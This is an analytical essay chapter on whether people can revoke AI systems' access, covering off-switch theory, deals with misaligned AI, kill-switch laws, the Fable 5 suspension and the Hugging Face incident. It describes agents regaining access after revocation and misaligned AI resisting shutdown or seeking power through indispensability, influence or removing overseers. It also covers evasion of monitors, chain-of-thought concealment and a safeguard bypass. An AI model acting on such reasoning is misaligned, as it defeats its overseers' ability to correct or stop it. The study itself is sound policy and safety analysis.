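Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if an AI system regards its goal as settled, the possibility that people will override it reduces its expected success by the probability of an override times the resulting loss. The system then has an incentive to reduce that expected loss by complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who can intervene, or removing them. Clark says it would choose whichever option required it to give up the least.

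Compliance may well be the easiest way for an AI system to keep access that others can withdraw. If a project takes 100 days and the system behaves well, it has about a 91% chance of finishing. Removing everyone's power to stop it would add only nine percentage points, which might not be worth the effort. A system with a goal that never ends would have more to gain from removing that power.

In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of when seeking power is rational for an AI system. The system has to be able to make plans and carry them out, and it has to consider plans that involve going "rogue", Carlsmith's term for seeking power in ways people didn't intend. It also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking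 into more computers but not have time to do it. Finally, its best rogue option has to look better to it than its best non-rogue option.

Carlsmith illustrates the last condition with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and spend her life on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds the lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

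Revocability affects several parts of this decision for an AI system. People may withdraw what it needs halfway through the attempt, which lowers its chance of success. If it fails, it loses the future access it would have had by behaving well. To put numbers on this, measure every outcome in days of use, so that compliance is worth 1,000 and a failed attempt is worth 2. If success is worth *V* and has probability *p*, the attempt is rational when

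*pV* + 2(1 − *p*) > 1,000.

With an even chance of success, *V* has to be about 2,000. With a 10% chance, it has to be nearly 10,000.

But if the operator plans to replace the system in 30 days, compliance is worth about 30, and at a 10% chance of success *V* needs to be only about 280. Frequent replacement gives a misaligned system less time to wait for an opportunity, but also less to lose by acting now.

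A long time horizon has mixed effects too. A patient system has more reason to behave because it cares more about the access it would otherwise lose. But Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under fairly mild conditions, more patient agents will give up more to control whether anyone presses their shutdown button.

All of this matters less as *p* approaches 1. Carlsmith points out that a system able to take over easily, by many routes, needn't worry about failure and can probably find a route it doesn't mind taking. Even a slight preference for having taken over is then enough to motivate it. Revocability therefore deters a system much more when its attempt might fail.

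### Paying AI systems to cooperate

People can also make the alternative to going rogue more attractive. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith calls this "rewarding cooperation". A company might give a system limited use of a secure computing cluster, or some say over what happens to future copies of its weights. If nobody knows what the system wants, the company could offer resources that are useful for almost any goal, or save a copy and reward it once people understand its motives better. Arbel and colleagues propose something similar for their AI-run corporations, where even a misaligned agent could work under narrow permissions in return for a small share of the resources.

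Redwood Research has worked out a version for models like CoCo-Q, which it thinks have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report the security holes it had found. The trustees could spend some of the money once people had checked part of the work, but most of it would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

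The payment has to make cooperation more attractive than rebellion, but a computing cluster might be useful to an AI system whether it cooperates or rebels. One solution is to pay only for cooperation that people can verify. Carlsmith adds that even an unconditional benefit, such as legal protection for all AI systems, can favor cooperation, because a system that overthrew the legal order would get little from it.

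Another difficulty is how much a system might demand. A few resources would satisfy a system with modest wants, but one that always wants more might demand a large share of the future. Carlsmith is most hopeful about the proposal for systems with limited or short-term wants, but people need it least for those systems because they are the least likely to attempt a takeover. The proposal could still get useful safety work out of a weak system with large ambitions, since that system has few other ways to pursue them.

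### Whether an AI system could believe the promise

Once an AI system confesses to sabotage, its principals have what they wanted and it has nothing left to bargain with. They can then keep the money, shut down the cluster or retrain the system. In terms of the model, the principals promised a low *λ* and have lost their main reason to keep it low. Redwood Research considers this commitment problem the main obstacle to deals.

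Carlsmith distinguishes ensuring that a promise to an AI system will be kept from giving the system enough evidence that it will be. A company can usually guarantee a reward delivered this week on its own computers. It has much less control over what a government or its own future management will do in ten years. The easiest rewards to guarantee therefore appeal to short-term motives, whereas the motives behind a takeover attempt are probably long-term.

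An AI system may find even a true promise hard to believe. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AI systems as epistemically vulnerable because people control so much of what they see. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, so a system might reasonably mistake a real offer for another test. Forethought wants companies to adopt honesty policies early, so that later models can find a public record of those policies. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this problem, since a very capable system should be good at telling true promises from false ones.

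*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that these barriers multiply. If a system sees a 20% chance that an offer is genuine and a 50% chance that people would let it keep the payment, it can expect a tenth of the offer on average. People could offer ten times as much, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous offer is harder to believe. The taxonomy also questions whether a company, or even everyone now alive, has the authority to commit the resources of the far future. It recommends deals that both sides can complete soon and verify. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the more basic question of whether AI systems want anything at all. Some researchers reply that this doesn't matter as long as payment changes what the systems do.

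Making the reward irrevocable would solve the credibility problem by giving the model the kind of asset that, according to the argument from revocability, AI systems lack. Redwood Research's foundation is a compromise. The company gives up the money, so the model has to trust the trustees instead, but the trustees can refuse harmful spending and keep most of the fund until later. A court or legislature could still take the money, and a model that expected this would value the offer less, though it might accept if its only alternative was near-certain replacement.

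### The off-switch game

So far, every system has regarded revocation as a loss. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe one that would have a reason to allow it. A robot is trying to do what is best for a human but is unsure what the human wants. It is considering an action that is worth *U* to her, and *U* may be positive or negative. The robot has three choices:

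- It can act without asking, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

If the human is rational, she allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

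*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains this with an example from Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. As far as it knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking immediately has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she says no, the value is 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

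The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might also mishear the answer. With these numbers, a 2% chance of confusing yes and no reduces the value of asking to about 39.7, so the assistant should book the hotel without asking. People make mistakes too, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a system may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, if she can't observe everything relevant to the decision.

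The main objection is that the incentive lasts only as long as the uncertainty. As the system watches people, it learns what they want, or thinks it does, and has less reason to ask. It might foresee this and avoid shutdown now, so that it could finish learning and then act on its own judgment. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of it, in which a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but that would make it less useful.

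A system that is sure of its goal may still have some reason to defer to people. Clark notes that it could value their intervention if it expected them to catch mistakes in how it pursued the goal. That reason would weaken as the system came to make fewer mistakes than the people checking it.

An off switch is still useful once a system seems to have learned what people want, because it may have learned the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines the approach behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns from people what to value, and finds that a sign error in how the machine represents those values can lead it to ignore a shutdown command. Such a machine could be confident that people were wrong to press the switch, and more observation wouldn't necessarily correct it.

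## How access is withdrawn and how long it takes

In the off-switch game, the human considers the robot's proposal before the robot acts, and the switch works immediately. Operators of real AI systems often learn what an agent is doing only after it has started. They then have to choose what to switch off, and switching it off takes time.

### Levels of revocation

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that no single button can shut off a powerful AI system, because it runs on many computers at once. Companies are instead building switches at several levels. For example, Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

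| Level | What ends | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One answer or action | The rest of the session |
| Session | One run of the agent | Other sessions, and anything the agent has already set in motion |
| Credential | Use of whatever that password, key or token opens | The model, and its use of other credentials |
| Account | All of one customer's use of a service | Other customers' agents, and the same customer's accounts elsewhere |
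| Model | All use of the model through the operator's service | Copies that others run, and finished work such as a live website |
| Hardware | Everything running on those chips | Copies on other chips |

Withdrawing access at the lower levels causes little disruption. If the booking-site agent does something odd, its user can end the session and lose a few minutes' work, whereas stopping the model would interrupt every other customer too. But a lower level works only if the operator knows what the agent is using. If the operator cancels one API token, the agent can still use a second one that nobody knows it has. An operator who is unsure how far a problem has spread may have to act at a higher level, which is more disruptive and probably takes longer.

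To withdraw access at the hardware level, people usually have to cut the power or disconnect machines. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorization, a kind of operating license. If the license expired regularly, people could end access by not renewing it. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip.

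### The parts of the access window

The access window, *W*, is the sum of three parts:

*W* = time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out

People who say "we could just unplug it" are usually thinking of the last part, which is often the shortest.

Detection time depends on monitoring, and an average detection rate can misrepresent it. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of them every time and 20 of them never. In the previous section's model, a secretly defiant system had the same 1% chance of discovery each day, so people would eventually catch it. But a system that used one of the 20 undetected methods could keep its access until people discovered it some other way.

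The time to decide includes ruling out a false alarm, finding someone with the authority to act, and weighing the consequences. It is short when few people rely on the system. OpenAI paused access to an internal model during limited, monitored use after staff saw unwanted behavior that earlier tests had missed. The model, which disproved a conjecture in geometry, was built to work on its own for very long periods. Staff wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. Pausing a model that millions of customers depend on would be a much harder decision.

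The sum gives the length of one period of access, but the system may get back in. Suppose each period lasts *W* on average, and after each revocation the system regains access with probability *r*. Its expected total access is then *W*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.9 and each period lasts one hour, the system gets ten hours of access on average. A single one-day period gives it more than that, even if it never gets back in. Fast detection can therefore make up for many failures to keep the system out. However, people who revoke access within minutes may not yet know how the system got it, so the system is more likely to regain it.

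### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026, a government order tested how fast Anthropic could withdraw a model. On June 9, the company had released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive told the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

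Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the directive didn't tell it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The shutdown was so broad partly because Anthropic lacked such a check, which would have let it comply with a much narrower measure.

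Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported just after midnight that Anthropic had disabled the models late on Friday. Anthropic therefore carried out the order in less than seven hours, including any time it spent working out how to comply. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days.

The directive cited national security without giving details. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The safeguards were supposed to keep the public from using the hacking abilities that Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5, and Anthropic had described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly. Kahn quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who had little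 sympathy for Anthropic because, in his view, it had repeatedly described its product as a munition and the government had come to believe it.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It said no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". Some observers saw it as further punishment for a company the Pentagon had already cut off in March.

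Anthropic seems to have had the better case on the technical question. In its later tests, several weaker models, including competitors' models, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little danger. But the tests took time, and a government that wants to decide quickly has to act before such tests are finished, so it will sometimes shut down a model for little benefit.

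Getting the models back took much longer than switching them off. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes a June 26 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks. That day the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, 19 days after the order, and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

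The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told corporate customers to look for sales platforms, internal tools and code-management systems that called the models automatically, and to disable or reroute them. Some integrations adopt the latest model by default, so a company could have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days without knowing it.

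This was about as easy as revoking a widely used model gets. Anthropic hosted the model on its own platforms, and other companies offered it only by arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic's older models stayed online and could take over much of the work. Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 tried to stay online. Human researchers had found the problem, so nobody had to catch an AI system hiding anything. The case is good evidence that carrying out a withdrawal can take only hours, even for a model available to hundreds of millions of people, but it is almost no evidence of how long detecting a problem takes.

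### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Detection took far longer the following month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal tests in which the company's agents gained unauthorized access to its systems and those of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on July 8, but the agents regained access the same day, and monitoring raised the alarm on July 19.

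OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alarm, so detection took nearly all of the 11 days from July 8 to July 19. The first revocation had hardly interrupted the agents' access.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the run didn't need to stop. The response that led to the July 8 revocation began on July 5, eight days after the alert. Staff already knew about the activity, so this delay came from their decision to let the run continue.

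OpenAI has since set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The 11-day window was 528 times as long as the 30 minutes staff now have, and 264 times as long as the two periods combined.

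That comparison makes the new rule look better than it is, because the rule's time limits start later. The 11 days began when the agents got back in. The first limit starts only when the monitoring detects something, and the second only when staff receive the alert, so neither starts if the monitoring misses the activity.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Part of that monitoring involves reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their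 chain of thought.

The rule may help most when staff are unsure whether to stop a run. On June 27, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run with a top-priority alert stops unless they can show there is no problem. False alarms will interrupt legitimate work, though, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

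Software can also do a lot in an hour. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 360 in an hour, and a hundred copies take 36,000. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. That would almost eliminate the time spent deciding, but nobody could catch a false alarm before the work stopped.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The June order relied on export controls, which Congress didn't design for AI emergencies. On July 23, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would give the government a power designed for such emergencies. They cited the Hugging Face incident in support, but Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated July 13, before anyone had disclosed the breach.

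The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Personal, academic and noncommercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would have to review these definitions every year.

Companies would have to remain able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving essential work to an earlier version.

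It could issue an emergency order once it had determined, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these had occurred outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator hadn't intended, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
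- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal its developer or operator hadn't intended, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without authorization.

The order would have to be proportionate. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. As in the Canadian bank freezes, the loss would come before the hearing, but here delaying the hearing would protect the public from an AI system that might use the time to do harm.

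Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue from the system. A company earning $50 billion a year from its system would make that much in three and a half hours, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it obey.

At the start of December 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before newly elected members take their seats in January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it.

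### Arguments over the Act

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, starts from the Hugging Face incident, which he takes as a warning that advanced models will stop at nothing to finish a task and that an environment built to contain one can fail. In response to people who think the government already has the tools it needs, he points to the June order, for which he says the government had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument, with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He compares the proposed power to recalls of contaminated food and defective cars, and cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep this capability.

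The June case supports him on procedure more than on technology. Anthropic could already switch off its models within hours, though no law required it to keep that ability. But the government's letter gave no detailed reasons, and its order, aimed at foreign nationals, also cut off Americans. Agreed thresholds and a choice of milder measures would have helped both sides. Anthropic's call for a statutory process also supports him on procedure, though it isn't an endorsement of this bill.

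A commentary in CyberScoop argues that the bill would build a point of failure into technology the country depends on, as AI agents become part of banking and other essential systems. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the related problem of how businesses would keep operating if a model they used disappeared. An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could do a lot of harm, but developers of hosted models already have such a switch, so requiring one by law adds little to that risk. The bill also directs the department to consider backup systems and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. The objection is a better reason to secure the switch and limit who can order its use than to go without one.

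The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) criticizes the bill as inspired by science fiction. The article imagines a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and then attacks the power grid. In July, real agents did regain access after people had revoked it. The damage was nothing like an attack on the grid, but these events make it harder to dismiss every such scenario.

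The bill might not even have applied to the incident its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, using a model OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so that exclusion should arguably lapse once a model gets out. But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", and it would still be unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. This is a serious gap, because developers test their most capable models before releasing them.

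The bill's timing is weak too. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, four days longer than the whole window in July. A responsible company would presumably act long before reporting. If the company were reluctant to act, the department might not hear of the problem in time to make it do so.

DW adds that the scheme would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, and reports concerns that models may one day be able to bypass a kill switch. Under the bill, interference with a shutdown would be a reason for an emergency order, but the order would go to the company whose switch had failed. If that company rented its computers, the bill wouldn't clearly let the department order the data center's owner to turn them off.

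## Systems that organizations cannot practically switch off

An organization can have a working kill switch and still be unwilling to use it. If an AI system schedules every operation in a hospital, switching it off means postponing surgery, so the managers who could give the order will hesitate. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it while shutdown becomes impractical. Premise 2 of the argument from revocability, that people can withdraw what an AI system uses, would then still be true, but premise 3, that they would do it in time, might be false.

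### When switching off costs too much

A system is entrenched when removing it would cost its users so much that they don't remove it. Let *C* be what the users would lose by switching the system off, *L* the damage they would suffer if it turned against them, and *q* the probability they give to its doing so. They keep the system as long as

*C* > *qL*,

so they switch it off only once *q* is above *C*/*L*. Suppose the hospital would lose $20 million by switching off its system and $400 million if the system did serious harm. Its managers will act once they think the chance of harm is above 5%. If they have a backup that cuts the cost of switching off to $4 million, a 1% chance is enough.

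Evidence against an AI system may build up slowly, so a higher threshold usually means a longer access window. The threshold also depends on who would suffer the damage. If 90% of the damage would fall on people outside the hospital, and the managers ignore that part, their *L* is only $40 million and they will wait to switch the system off until they think the chance of harm is 50%.

The cost of switching off comes from several sources, and an organization can reduce each in a different way:

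| Source | Why switching off is expensive | What would make it cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | The people who used to do the work have left or are out of practice | Regular practice without the system |
| Software built on top | Other programs and automated tasks stop working | Standard connections that let another model take over |
| Certification | A replacement needs approval before anyone can use it | Approving replacements in advance |
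| Contracts | The organization owes payments, or has promised customers a service that needs the system | Clauses that allow an early exit |
| No fallback | Nothing else can do the work in the meantime | A second supplier or a manual procedure |

Switching off an AI system can harm the people making the decision more than it harms their organization. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes controllers who recognize that they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to. Powerful investors may stand to lose money, or managers may have staked their reputations on the project and find it hard to admit that it has gone wrong. They may then keep a system their organization would be better off without.

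### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The best recent test of entrenchment is the US Defense Department's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Military staff used Claude partly through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analyzes intelligence and helps choose targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude and Maven together to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran.

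Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for anything lawful. The Pentagon also worried about relying on a system that somebody else could revoke. After US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether its AI had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, took it as a threat to access. Fortune (2026) quotes him recalling his fear that the software might go down or refuse a request during the next fight, with no alternative available.

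On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to do so. In *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, Ma (2026) attributes the exception to how few AI companies could operate in classified settings. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries.

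A March 6 memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a 180-day deadline for carrying out the order. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with "no viable alternative". Exempted units could keep using Claude after the phase-out, Reuters reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

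The memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" but allowed six more months of use, during a war in which the military was relying on Claude. Officials thought either that the catastrophe was unlikely or that stopping at once would be worse. A second memo, dated April 2, repeated the first almost word for word but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk.

The second memo also reset the deadline. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline moved from August 27, six months after the public order, to September 2 and then to September 29. Each level of the hierarchy took time to pass the order on. The Air Force took seven weeks to issue its own version, less than a page long. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on July 9, asking them to list all their uses of Anthropic's products by August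 1 and remove the products by September 1. Even compiling the list was difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may not know that an application uses Claude.

Many users didn't want to stop using Claude. One technologist told reporters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with it. Air Force Times also describes developers who would lose the agents they had made to sift data, and staff who had gone back to searching large datasets in Microsoft Excel. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle first. Delaying made sense for someone who thought a settlement likely, since an agency that removed Claude promptly might have to pay again to bring it back.

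Claude was still in use when the public deadline of August 27 passed. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, about seven months after the order, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

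In the summer, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but in September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against the company in a parallel case. Seventeen former national security officials then asked the appeals court to rehear the case, as Vincent reported in DefenseScoop in October 2026.

### Minutes to swap the model, months to retrain people

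A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another on a classified network was simple. The magazine reported that the swap takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the model takes far longer. Experienced users learn a model's quirks, such as which prompts work badly and which answers need a second look. After a swap, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine she worried that automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, might increase slightly while users got used to the replacement.

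Software built on top of Claude was another obstacle. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Palantir therefore had to rebuild parts of Maven as well as choose another model.

Certification delayed the change less than some people expected. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, told reporters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven made the change in well under seven months. The Pentagon may have done this partly by relaxing its own rules. Kane and Chaudhry describe a board, set up in January, that can waive testing requirements that aren't in statute, and a policy of adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. An organization that writes its own certification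 rules can remove this obstacle to replacing a system whenever it likes, but it then relies on a less tested replacement.

It is hard to tell how much worse off the users were. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, which gave him a strong motive to say so. A contractor quoted by Air Force Times called Claude the best and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference on the military's general AI portal, which didn't allow agents or inbox access.

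The Pentagon removed Claude from the classified networks, although the process was slow and expensive. Claude was the only model on those networks when the order came, its users liked it, and the country was at war. It was probably the strongest candidate in 2026 for an AI system too useful to remove, so its removal counts against the idea that usefulness alone can make a system permanent.

Premise 3 requires more than eventual removal, though. Seven months is a very long access window, and in June Anthropic disabled two models for everybody in less than seven hours. The Pentagon could have cut off Claude on the first day and accepted the disruption, but it chose not to because its quarrel was about contract terms and nobody had caught Claude sabotaging anything. With evidence of sabotage, *q* would have been much higher and the Pentagon would presumably have acted faster. The seven months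 therefore suggest how an organization will act when it considers a danger real but not urgent, not how long an emergency shutdown would take. Early evidence against a misaligned system might also make the danger look real but not urgent.

The removal was also easier than future ones might be because Claude didn't resist and, as Kahn describes it, the military's version was closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Removing an AI system that ran supply lines by itself would leave a bigger gap.

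The platform also survived the loss of the model. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. Those systems would have been the obvious fallbacks if the Pentagon ever had to remove Maven. Maven is therefore getting harder to give up, even though the Pentagon can now change the model inside it fairly easily.

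### Government computers that outlive their replacements

Much simpler technology has stayed in place far longer. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 11 critical computer systems most in need of modernizing. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. The agencies knew about these risks but kept the systems running because the work couldn't stop.

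The Individual Master File, which holds the tax records of individual Americans, dates from the 1960s. The IRS has tried for decades to replace it, but in 2023 GAO found that the agency had suspended two projects essential to doing so. Most of the sources of entrenchment apply to the file: few programmers still know its languages, other systems depend on it, and no fallback could process a year's tax returns.

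In January 2023, the system that sends safety notices to pilots failed, and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for about an hour and a half. Airlines delayed or canceled more than 11,000 flights. Contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronizing the main database with its backup, so the backup was no help. Switching the system off to check for suspected tampering would have grounded the same planes.

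The next year, GAO reported that the FAA considered 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable. Seventeen of these were especially worrying, and the FAA didn't expect to finish replacing them for at least six years.

People entrenched these systems by building on them year after year, though the systems had no interest in surviving and persuaded nobody to keep them. An AI system that did want to survive could speed this up by, for example, writing software that only it could easily maintain. Clark lists becoming indispensable among the ways such a system might avoid being overridden. For now, a language model is much easier to replace than a tax database, because competing models accept instructions in the same plain English. That may change as AI systems run for years and accumulate records, custom tools and working arrangements that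 a replacement can't use.

### Formal power without practical power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could become dependent in this way without any AI system plotting against them. In its account, economies and governments serve people's interests moderately well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't function without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it would harm itself by treating all of them badly. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

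If AI systems could do nearly all of this work, institutions would lose that reason to look after people. Competition would push them in the same direction. A company that insisted on human review of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that kept humans in charge of its defenses might fall behind other states. Companies and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, even before it did.

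All of this raises *C* in the earlier formula. An organization that switched off its AI systems would have fewer people able to take over the work, and would fall behind every competitor that kept its own running. Each organization might prefer that all of them depend less on AI, yet be unwilling to go first.

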